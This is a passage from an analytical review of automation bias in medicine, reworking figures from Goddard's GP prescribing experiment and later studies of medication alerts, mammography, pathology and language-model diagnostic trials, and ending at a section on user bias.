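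People watch a system less closely when it is highly but not perfectly reliable, so making it more reliable can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Madhavan (2007) put the lower limit at about 70% reliability, below which performance suffers or people stop using the aid.

The setting includes workplace culture. One study found that people misused decision support more where attitudes to it were negative and shared by colleagues. Goddard inferred that a better working culture might help, but the correlation could also arise because a bad system causes both the misuse and the attitudes.

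### Proposed remedies

The review also collected ways to reduce automation bias. The table separates remedies researchers had tried from those that Goddard or others had only proposed.

| Remedy | Findings | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display advice less prominently | Prominent wrong advice changed more decisions in one study, but in another the position on the screen made no difference | Experiments, in conflict |
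| Update the system's stated confidence with each piece of advice | People relied on it more appropriately than when they saw one overall figure | One experiment |
| Describe the situation instead of recommending an action | Imperfect advice appeared to mislead fewer people | One experiment |
| Explain the system's reasoning | People relied on it more appropriately | One experiment |
| Make users accountable | Errors fell in two studies but not in a third | Experiments, in conflict |
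| Train users | Commission errors fell in one study, and another found no effect | Experiments, in conflict |
| Improve the workplace culture | None on the remedy itself | Conjecture from a correlation |
| Match the system to the user's way of thinking | None on the remedy itself | Conjecture |

Some of the evidence on prominence came from medicine, in Berner's study of a diagnostic program. Most of the other experiments took place in aviation or used laboratory tasks, and the evidence for each remedy came from only one to three studies. Knowing how confident the system is may help both a pilot deciding what to do about ice on the wings and a doctor choosing an antibiotic, but it would have to be tested with doctors.

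In the study where telling people they were accountable had no effect, those who already felt accountable still made fewer errors. In their early work, Mosier and Skitka also found fewer errors among people who felt accountable.

Training reduced complacency more consistently than it reduced automation bias, and so did varying the system's reliability over time. Varying reliability kept people alert in simulators, but hospitals would not deliberately make their software less reliable, so this finding is of little practical use in that form.

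A remedy might also make people less willing to accept correct advice. If a doctor overlooks a wrong recommendation because it is in small type at the edge of the screen, the doctor will presumably overlook some correct ones there too. Displaying advice this way would look like a success if researchers counted only the errors that follow wrong advice.

### Confirmation bias as a synonym

The thesis lists confirmation bias, over-reliance and automation-induced complacency among the terms that authors had used for automation bias. Complacency at least overlaps with automation bias, but confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, and it can occur without a machine. Challen and colleagues (2019) define automation bias and confirmation bias separately.

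Treating automation bias and user bias as the same thing obscures the source of the false belief, which was different for Dr Hall and Dr Marsh in the invented sickle-cell case. Dr Marsh explained away a correct recommendation to fit what he already believed, which is confirmation bias. Telling both doctors to be more sceptical of the software would have helped Dr Hall but encouraged Dr Marsh to dismiss the correct recommendation.

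A harder case is a doctor who believes that a man with chest pain has indigestion, when the man is having a heart attack and the computer wrongly reads his ECG as normal. If the doctor sends him home, a wrong decision follows wrong output, as in automation bias, but the doctor might have sent him home anyway and accepted the reading because it agreed with the diagnosis. Goddard recognised that this makes automation bias hard to measure, since people who follow wrong advice may have held the same wrong opinion beforehand. Counting only negative consultations excludes these people, and using a control group allows for them on average. A simple count of how often users agree with wrong advice includes them without any correction.

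Authors might have conflated the two terms because both biases can contribute to a single mistake. Once a program has proposed a diagnosis, a clinician may look for findings that support it and discount the rest. Confirmation bias then acts on a belief that came from the machine, and makes the machine's error harder to correct. But with one name for both biases, a researcher had no ready way to describe a doctor who was mistaken before the computer produced anything.

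## Goddard's prescribing experiment with general practitioners, 2012–2014

Most studies in the review had recorded overturned decisions only as a by-product, and Goddard found no healthcare study of automation bias that reported how reliable its software was. She therefore ran an experiment in which she set the software's error rate. Twenty-six general practitioners (GPs) in Britain's National Health Service each prescribed for 20 fictional patients (520 cases in total). For each patient, they typed a prescription, saw advice from a simulated decision-support system, and could then change the prescription. The advice was wrong for six of the 20 patients.

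### The simulated system

One of the patients was a 23-year-old man who had banged his elbow in a fall six weeks earlier. He had an infected bursa, the small sac of fluid that cushions the joint. The elbow was red and swollen, he had a mild fever, and the fluid had a very high white blood cell count. The correct prescription was flucloxacillin, an antibiotic, with a painkiller. The wrong advice was an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, which would ease the pain but leave the infection untreated. Goddard told the GPs to assume that every diagnosis was correct, so they only had to choose the treatment.

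The GPs rated their confidence in each prescription from 1 to 6. The next page showed the software's advice, which gave a drug, a dose and a frequency. The GPs then either kept their prescription or typed a new one, and rated their confidence again. They could not return to the description of the patient after seeing the advice, because people sometimes improve an answer on a second reading and Goddard did not want to credit the software with that improvement. But a GP in an ordinary surgery could have reread the notes to check a doubtful suggestion.

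Goddard made the advice correct 70% of the time, a figure she took from Madhavan's work in aviation. She read Madhavan as finding that people become more watchful when an aid is less reliable than this, and so make fewer automation bias errors. The information page warned GPs that some answers might be incorrect, apparently without telling them how many. For each GP, the program randomly chose three of the ten "medium" cases and three of the ten "hard" cases to come with wrong advice.

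Six people, including two specialists in health informatics, tried out the study beforehand. One followed incorrect advice to change a patient's antidepressant from fluoxetine to duloxetine, and described "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

Goddard had calculated that she needed 72 participants, but a first appeal through professional contacts produced only one. She had planned to put half of the participants under time pressure, but dropped this after the first appeal because there were too few people to divide into two groups. She then paid a mailing company to email 3,005 GPs, of whom 119 opened the message and 23 clicked through to the study. Colleagues passed the invitation on to a few more, and 26 GPs finished all 20 cases.

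### Twenty-seven lost answers

The GPs prescribed correctly in 262 of the 520 cases (50.4%) before seeing the advice and in 303 (58.3%) afterwards. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 68 cases (13.1%) and a right one to a wrong one in 27 (5.2%). In the other 425 cases they were right both times or wrong both times.

The 5.2% rate is slightly below the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues had found in their review, but like those rates it depends on how often the advice was wrong. If the advice had been wrong in only 5% of cases, and the GPs had responded to wrong suggestions as they did here, the rate would have been below 1%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly warns that the figures from a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong do not carry over directly to practice.

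Goddard also divides the 27 harmful switches by the 156 pieces of wrong advice and concludes that the GPs followed 17.3% of it. They may well have followed more, because the 27 exclude cases where a GP replaced one wrong prescription with the wrong one on the screen. Those cases count as wrong both before and after the advice.

A harmful switch was possible only if the GP began with the right prescription and the advice was wrong. Goddard does not report how many such cases there were, but the number can be estimated. Because the program assigned the wrong advice at random, the GPs probably began with the right prescription about as often in cases with wrong advice as in the others. The table below is based on that assumption, and on the assumption that all 27 harmful switches followed wrong advice and all 68 helpful ones followed correct advice.

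| Before the switch | Estimated cases | Switches | Share switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP right, advice wrong | 79 | 27 | 34% |
| GP wrong, advice right | 181 | 68 | 38% |

On this estimate, the GPs abandoned about a third of their correct answers when wrong advice contradicted them. This figure is much more worrying than 5.2%, and more useful to someone designing a prescribing system.

The table covers disagreements in which either the GP or the program was right. The GPs switched to the program's advice in 38% of cases when the advice was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they seem to have had little ability to tell good advice from bad. They also felt no less confident after a harmful switch than after a helpful one.

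Goddard reached a similar conclusion by comparing the GPs' switches with chance. Of the 95 switches between a right and a wrong prescription, 28.4% were from right to wrong. If the GPs had switched without regard to the quality of the advice, the expected share would have been about 30%, because 30% of the advice was wrong and their initial prescriptions were right about half the time. The difference was not statistically significant. But with only 95 switches, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 38%, so the GPs may have had a modest ability to tell good advice from bad that the experiment was too small to detect.

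### How accurate the advice has to be

The same counts give a rough idea of how bad the advice could become before it did more harm than good. The GPs corrected a wrong prescription after 18.7% of the correct pieces of advice (68 of 364) and changed a correct prescription to a wrong one after 17.3% of the wrong pieces (27 of 156). If *p* is the share of advice that is correct and these rates stay fixed, the advice improves 0.187*p* of prescriptions and worsens 0.173(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is about 0.48, so advice that was right more often than that would help on balance.

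This break-even point is close to the GPs' own accuracy of 50.4% because doctors who give way equally often to good and bad advice benefit from any system that is right more often than they are. More accurate doctors therefore need more accurate software to benefit. If specialists were initially right in 80% of cases and gave way as readily as these GPs did, the advice would have to be right about 78% of the time to avoid net harm.

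In practice, the switching rates would probably change with the accuracy of the advice. Doctors would presumably notice if a program was wrong half the time, and would follow it less. If they reduced their use of good and bad advice by the same proportion, the break-even point would stay the same, but the gains above it and the losses below it would be smaller. If they became better at catching bad advice in particular, the break-even point would fall. Doctors using a program that is right 95% of the time might stop checking it, which would let through a much larger share of its errors.

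The order of the errors may matter as well. Goddard cites Wickens and Xu, who suggested that people's trust in an automated aid drops most sharply when it first fails. Sanchez found that people relied more on an aid whose errors came together at the beginning or end of a session than on one that made errors throughout. Goddard randomised the order of the cases but did not record where in the sequence each GP met the wrong advice.

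The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. A system that was right far more than 48% of the time could still do more harm than good if its rare mistakes were dangerous.

### Whether it was reasonable to follow the advice

If a GP is right half the time and a program is right 70% of the time, following the program seems sensible. One could then argue that the 27 lost answers resulted from a sensible policy and that the GPs showed no bias. The table below compares what the GPs did with three simple policies. The last row again assumes that the GPs' initial answers were right equally often whether the advice was right or wrong.

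| Use of the advice | Correct prescriptions out of 520 |
|---|---|
| Ignore all of it | 262 (50%) |
| What the GPs did | 303 (58%) |
| Adopt all of it | 364 (70%) |
| Adopt it only when it is right | about 443 (85%) |

The GPs would have made 61 more correct prescriptions if they had accepted all of the program's suggestions, so on average they relied on it too little. They kept a wrong prescription in about 113 cases when the program showed the correct one, four times as often as they gave up a correct one. Some of the 113 may have been disagreements about treatment, since Goddard generally marked a decision not to prescribe as wrong unless the GP outlined an acceptable alternative. Even so, under-reliance was probably worse for these patients than automation bias.

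This makes the objection a serious one, but the table uses information that the GPs did not have. They apparently did not know that the advice was right 70% of the time, and they probably did not know that their own accuracy was only 50%. A GP who expected to be right 80% of the time would have had no good reason to adopt every suggestion.

Jovchevski and colleagues answer a version of the objection in which people defer because they lack confidence in their own judgment. They accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks that people cannot check. But they argue that trust is well calibrated only when it matches what the system can do, however unsure the user feels. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, but an AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that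 the system's data include too few people with irregular incomes. If the officer defers anyway because the system is usually accurate, the decision is biased.

The example is persuasive because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the system about this applicant. Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing when they treat losing a correct judgment as a sign of too much trust. Even someone whose trust is perfectly calibrated will lose some right answers when the adviser is wrong. Judged by the results of all 520 cases, the GPs trusted the advice too little.

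Jovchevski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Klingbeil and others (2024), in which people playing a game decided whether to cooperate with a partner. Among players who thought the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. This is better evidence of a bias towards machines, because the players responded to the AI label and not to a record of good advice. Goddard made no such comparison, and her GPs might have switched just as often if a colleague had made the same suggestions.

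The GPs were bad at choosing which advice to follow. A GP who had prescribed an antibiotic for the infected elbow had good reason to reject ibuprofen, because the patient had a fever and there were white cells in the fluid. Dropping the antibiotic meant disregarding evidence the GP had already used, unless the first answer was a guess, as some may have been. The GPs' average initial confidence was 3.76 out of 6 in the prescriptions they changed and 4.5 in those they kept. But the lower figure covers all switches, so it does not show how sure they were of the 27 right answers they gave up.

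Goddard proposed a follow-up experiment in which each piece of advice would come with a link to official guidance and the program would record whether the GP opened it. This would help to distinguish GPs who read the guidance and still made a mistake from those who accepted the suggestion without looking.

### Who changed their prescriptions

Twenty-four of the 26 GPs changed at least one prescription, and 15 changed at least one from right to wrong. Those who switched more often also made more of these harmful switches. This correlation arises partly because harmful switches count towards the total, but one would also expect it if the GPs could not tell good advice from bad.

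GPs who trusted the simulated system more switched prescriptions more often. Goddard asked about this trust only at the end, so the switching may have led to the trust. Trust in decision support generally, which she asked about at the start, made no difference. Four GPs said they had found the simulator unreliable, yet each had changed between two and four prescriptions, and two had given up correct answers.

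GPs were clearly more likely to change a prescription when they were less confident about it, but confidence was a weaker guide to which GPs switched most. When Goddard grouped the participants by their average confidence and their trust in the simulator, trust had a significant effect on the number of switches and confidence did not. She also found no sign that high trust and low confidence reinforced each other, although earlier work on reliance had led her to expect this.

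GPs with fewer years of clinical experience switched considerably more often than their senior colleagues, but were not significantly less accurate either before or after the advice. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, later found that non-specialists had the most to gain from decision support and were also the most susceptible to automation bias. Goddard's results on switching fit the finding about gains at least as well as the finding about susceptibility.

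The difference in switching between hard and medium cases was not statistically significant, although Goddard's abstract lists difficulty among the factors that influenced switching. Her p-value of 0.06 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.12. The cases did differ in difficulty, since the GPs got fewer of the hard ones right at the first attempt.

How often GPs used decision support at work was unrelated to switching, and Goddard found no difference between the younger and older halves of the group. None of the factors had a significant effect on harmful switches. Trust in the simulator and lack of clinical experience came closest to significance, but 27 harmful switches among 15 GPs are too few to show whether either had an effect. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about which GPs change a prescription after advice, but very little about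 which ones do so when the advice is wrong.

### Marking the answers, and the missing time pressure

The GPs wrote their prescriptions in their own words, so Goddard had to judge which were correct. Some GPs left out the dose in their first answer. She marked such an answer as right if the GP then followed advice to give a wrong dose, and as wrong if the GP then added the correct dose. She reasoned that the direction of the change mattered more than whether an answer met an absolute standard. But this rule counted unclear cases as switches, so the counts of helpful and harmful switches are both probably a little too high.

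A pharmacist and two hospital clinicians marked a sample of 20 cases, with 85% agreement. They marked only the first answers and could see the second ones, so the check could not reveal this problem. Like the earlier studies of overturned decisions, the experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the switches may have come from reconsidering rather than from the advice.

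Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the experiment in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in 2014, with the same 26 GPs and main figures as the thesis. The thesis is more useful for checking those figures because it includes the four counts behind them, the text of all 20 cases and the marking rules. It also cautions that percentages calculated over 520 cases ignore differences between GPs and may not apply elsewhere. Lyell and colleagues cite the experiment only as evidence that GPs make commission errors, which is safer than quoting 5.2% as the rate of automation bias in general practice.

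Goddard had expected GPs with less time to follow more wrong advice, but the experiment could not test this. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) later examined time pressure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without AI. Like Goddard, the researchers measured how often participants changed a correct initial answer to a wrong one. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, this happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, and time pressure did not make it more frequent. But when the experts followed wrong advice under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Goddard counted each prescription only as right or wrong, so she could have missed such an effect even with enough GPs to keep her original design.

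## Later experiments with clinicians, from prescribing alerts to language models

Goddard recorded which prescriptions the GPs in her study changed, but not whether they had checked the advice first. In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera explained automation bias mainly in terms of checking, arguing that people over-rely on a machine when its output takes a lot of effort to verify.

Divided attention could not explain why the bias also appeared in some single tasks but not others. Lyell and Coiera suggest that these tasks may differ in how hard the output is to verify. A doctor can check an allergy alert by reading one line of the record, but checking a dose alert for a patient with failing kidneys requires finding a recent blood test, looking up the drug and doing a calculation. The effort of verifying also seems to add up across simultaneous tasks, which would explain why people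 with many tasks are so prone to the bias.

If this is right, people should follow wrong advice more often when there is more to verify.

### Prescribing alerts

Lyell and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 120 medical students. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, working from a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In three cases, the software warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one. In the last three, the students knew that the alerts were switched off.

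The decision support was therefore wrong in half of the cases where students received it. Students were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect. They were also told to check the alerts against a drug reference available from the prescribing screen, and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

| Decision support | Cases in which students missed the dangerous prescription | Cases in which students withheld a safe medicine |
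|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

When the decision support was wrong, students missed a dangerous prescription about 1.6 times as often as with no support, and withheld a safe medicine almost nine times as often. Both ratios are well above Goddard's pooled ratio of 1.26, which came mostly from studies of ECG reading. Many people misread those ECGs in the same way without the computer, but few students would have withheld a safe medicine without a warning.

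Some of the students who withheld a safe medicine may have done so out of caution rather than trust, since leaving out a drug can seem less risky than giving a harmful one. But they could have found out from the reference whether the medicine was safe.

The students made about 57 errors of either kind per 100 cases without support, 14 with correct support and 142 with wrong support. At these rates, the software could be wrong in about a third of cases before it did more harm than good. That estimate favours the software, because every list contained a dangerous medicine to catch. On a real ward most orders are safe, so correct alerts would prevent fewer errors.

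The results did not support the prediction about complexity. Simple cases had three medicines, while complex ones had eight and far more facts about the patient that could make a medicine unsafe. When the decision support was wrong, students missed the dangerous prescription in 79% of simple cases and 75% of complex ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation made no clear difference either.

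*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a further analysis of the same experiment, helps to explain this result. The software logged each time a student opened a page of the drug reference. When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time in it without decision support, 26.6% with wrong support and 18.2% with correct support. The reduced checking with correct support is partly harmless, because a correct alert shows the student which medicine to look up. Wrong support gave no such help, yet students still checked less with it than with no support.

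The students spent 33.6% of their time in the reference in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. Given how long the cases typically took, that is roughly a minute in both, although the complex cases had five more medicines to check. They opened the page for the dangerous medicine about as often in complex cases as in simple ones, so they were probably choosing sensibly which pages to read. The number of medicines on a list may therefore be a poor measure of how hard the list is to verify.

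When the decision support was wrong, 46% of the students who opened the page on the dangerous medicine still missed the error. The figure was 35% among students without decision support, so much of the problem was an ordinary failure to find or understand the warning. Of the students who looked up a falsely flagged medicine, 45.9% still withheld it. The researchers call this failure "looking-but-not-seeing". It resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, except that a student who misreads a page does not knowingly reject the evidence on it.

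Students who missed a dangerous prescription experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it. This doesn't fit well with the theory that people defer to machines because they are overloaded. It fits better with the idea that they defer to save effort, though it may only mean that checking raised the load of the students who did it.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* concludes that reduced checking very likely caused errors. That is plausible, but the researchers did not assign students to check or not, and those who checked more may also have known more about medicines. The difference in time was also small. Students who missed a dangerous prescription spent 24.7% of their time in the reference, compared with 28.4% for those who did not.

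### Wrong and missing marks on mammograms

To check the software's reading of a mammogram, a radiologist has to do the whole task of interpreting the image. The evidence is already on the screen, and no reference page gives the answer.

In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the design. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

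| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the least and most experienced readers was less than three percentage points when the suggestions were correct and almost 26 points when they were wrong. A department that assessed its radiologists only on days when the software worked well would therefore see little difference between them.

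These falls of 37 to 60 points are larger than the harm from the wrong suggestions, because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones and so include whatever help the correct ones gave. Separating the two effects would require ratings of the same mammograms by unaided readers.

Taib and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to study how readers respond when AI fails to mark a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, so the missing marks may have affected where they looked as well as how they judged what they saw.

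The study is small, and the researchers deliberately chose a test set with many AI errors. Its results are compatible with the Swedish screening trial, in which AI support raised overall sensitivity. That trial counted every cancer, so gains on cancers the software marked could outweigh losses on those it missed.

Radiologists might also defer to a colleague. Gaube and colleagues tested this in 2021 by giving physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the advice impaired diagnostic accuracy about as much under either label. In Klingbeil's game, only the AI label had a significant effect, but the players were deciding whether to trust a partner, so Gaube's study is the better guide to medicine. If Gaube's result holds, much of what researchers measure as automation bias in clinicians is a general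 difficulty in rejecting bad advice.

### Erroneous advice from a language model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can propose a diagnosis and justify it fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that such output is especially hard to verify. A doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one independently. The review presents this as an untested hypothesis. The mammography results complicate it, because radiologists made errors even with the image in front of them.

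An early trial found little sign that physicians relied too much on a language model. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians six written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians with access failed to benefit from a system that did much better than they did. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed good suggestions, but the trial did not measure the reason. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial of GPT-4 in patient-care tasks that found a modest improvement.

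Goh's trial used the model's own answers, so it was not designed to show the effect of wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically.

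The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The 22 in the control group could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the physicians could also use conventional resources and were free to ignore the model. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted it.

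Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

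The averages appear to cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores was about 28 points on the cases with errors. The gap would be larger among physicians who consulted the model. Scores also varied more in the group given faulty advice, as one would expect if the advice made some answers worse and did not affect others.

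The problem with the study by Qazi and colleagues is that its control group received good advice. Physicians given flawed advice therefore both received misleading suggestions and went without three helpful ones. A physician who spotted and ignored every error could still score lower than a colleague whom ChatGPT had helped.

In the prescribing experiment, students missed 77.8% of dangerous prescriptions with wrong alerts and 8.3% with correct ones, a gap of 69.5 points. Compared with having no alerts, wrong alerts raised the miss rate by 28.7 points and correct alerts lowered it by 40.8. The split could be quite different for language models, particularly if access to good advice adds little, as in Goh's trial. A third group without ChatGPT would have made it possible to measure this split.

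The finding that erroneous advice lowered performance still matters because these physicians had recently been trained in the weaknesses of language models, could consult other sources and did not have to use ChatGPT. Since all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course made them more resistant to such advice.

The physicians in this trial worked from finished written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that listened and made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. It too reports a signal of over-reliance. The bias is harder to measure at that stage, because a physician who has not yet settled on a diagnosis cannot switch from a right answer to a wrong one. A wrong suggestion might instead keep the physician from asking a question that would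 have revealed the right answer, and only a comparison with unaided consultations could detect that.

### Partial adoption in pathology

All these experiments scored answers as right or wrong, or marked them against a rubric, but a user can also move part of the way towards a machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) examined these partial shifts in the pathology experiment whose 38 harmful switches Jovchevski and colleagues cite.

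The 28 participants, mostly pathologists with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The estimate affects treatment because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and miss a mutation, and the patient may receive the wrong drug.

The experts first made all 20 estimates alone. Two weeks later they estimated the same images with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working program whose errors had not been planted for the study. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others, which came from sources unlike its training data.

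Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. The experts moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one. Goddard's GPs had made more helpful switches (68) than harmful ones (27).

The switches did more harm than good to the decision to send a sample for sequencing, yet the average estimate was closer to the truth with AI than without it. Both are possible because an estimate can improve a great deal without crossing the 25% threshold. An estimate can also cross the threshold with hardly any change, but few of the harmful switches can have been that small, since the final estimates were wrong by an average of 23.6 percentage points.

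To measure partial adoption, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the user moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first said 40%, saw a prediction of 20% and settled on 30% gave the advice a weight of 0.5. The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives values below 0 when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they move past it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. But their version ignores the direction of the change. If the same expert had moved from 40% to 60%, away from the prediction, the weight would be 0.33.

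Rosbach and colleagues also estimated the weights with a regression that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction. The researchers call this a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that the experts' estimates moved towards the AI's.

A weight of 0.44 does not necessarily indicate bias. If two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best policy is to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite this benchmark, along with evidence that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. In an earlier study, GPs using AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way.

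The regression may also overstate the AI's influence. If an expert ignored the prediction and estimated the image again, the new estimate and the AI's prediction would both tend towards the truth, so they would often lie on the same side of the first estimate. This would appear in the regression as AI influence. A control group that estimated every image twice without AI would have shown how large this effect was and how many of the 38 harmful switches would have happened anyway. It would also have shown how much of the improvement came from practice, since the unaided round always came first.

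Better evidence of undue influence comes from cases where the AI was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate. The experts gave its predictions less weight in these cases, but still moved their estimates towards them. They seem to have had some ability to recognise poor advice, though not enough to disregard it.

In an editorial on an earlier study of biased AI predictions, Rohan Khera and others warned that time pressure was likely to compound errors from automation bias, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The pathology results give this warning limited support.

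| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Regression coefficient for the AI's prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error after a harmful switch (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The experts relied on the AI somewhat more when they had less time, and on average this seems to have helped them. Rosbach and colleagues' conclusion that time pressure made automation bias more severe is based on only 19 harmful switches in each condition. The errors varied widely, so a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of a pathologist's normal work, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

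Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. On the scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up in experience, or by 0.18 between those with under five years and those with over 15. Only two participants were in the least experienced group, but the direction matches the mammography study. Experts who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with it had reassured them.

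Rosbach and colleagues found a 7% rate of harmful switches, which they take as a sign of robustness because it falls within the 6% to 11% range in Goddard's review. This agreement is weak evidence, since studies with different error rates can have similar totals even when their participants relied on the advice to quite different degrees.

### Simulated cases and high error rates

Researchers make the advice wrong unusually often because rare errors would give them very little data. The 22 physicians who received flawed advice in Qazi's trial had 132 cases between them. If the advice had been wrong 2% of the time, they would have met about three errors in total.

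A high rate of wrong suggestions in an experiment exaggerates the total harm. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the inexperienced readers' two scores average out to about 62% correct. If only 2% had been wrong and the readers had responded in the same way, they would have been correct about 78% of the time.

Clinicians might have responded differently if the software had almost always been right, because people tend to check such software less. An experiment with many errors could therefore understate the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow in practice, even though it overstates the number of patients affected.

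*Augmentation or erosion?* says that the 12 errors in 40 cases far exceed the error rate of systems in clinical use. That may be true of good mammography software, but the same review describes a much worse system, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test covering 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The experimental error rates are not inflated compared with a program like this, although so many false alarms may make staff more likely to ignore it than to trust it.

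The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Qazi and colleagues wrote errors into the advice, and Dratsch and colleagues invented the whole system. Invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than those that real software makes. The pathology experiment avoided this problem by using a real program, but its researchers could not control how often or how badly it failed. One advantage of planting errors is that the results of the ChatGPT-4o trial do not depend on the model's quality. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but the trial measured how physicians respond when shown one.

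Simulated cases also change how people check. A mistake harms no patient, so participants may take less care than they would at work. They also cannot ask the patient another question, order a test or see how the illness develops, any of which might expose a wrong diagnosis. Both differences would make automation bias look worse than it is in a clinic. But participants who suspect researchers are testing them may check more than usual.

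Short experiments cannot measure the effects of months of use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose hospitals had introduced software that marks possible growths during colonoscopy. Working without the software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. If the software was the cause, routine use may weaken the skill that clinicians need to catch its errors.

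*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which the researchers call compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's output. They also found no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans.

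The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is little evidence about automation bias. If the chatbot was usually right, a physician who copied its assessment would often have written much the same thing alone. A few copied errors among many sound notes would not make the two sets look different either. To find those errors, the researchers would have to compare the notes on patients the chatbot got wrong with notes on similar patients whose physicians worked without it.

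## How user bias came to be named separately, and how to tell the two apart

The experiments so far measured how clinicians responded to advice, but did not vary the patient's race, sex or other group while keeping the medical facts the same, so they could not show whether prejudice had affected a clinician's decision. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning pay more attention to such prejudices, and they introduced the terms "user interaction bias" and "user bias".

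### From web clicks to prejudice

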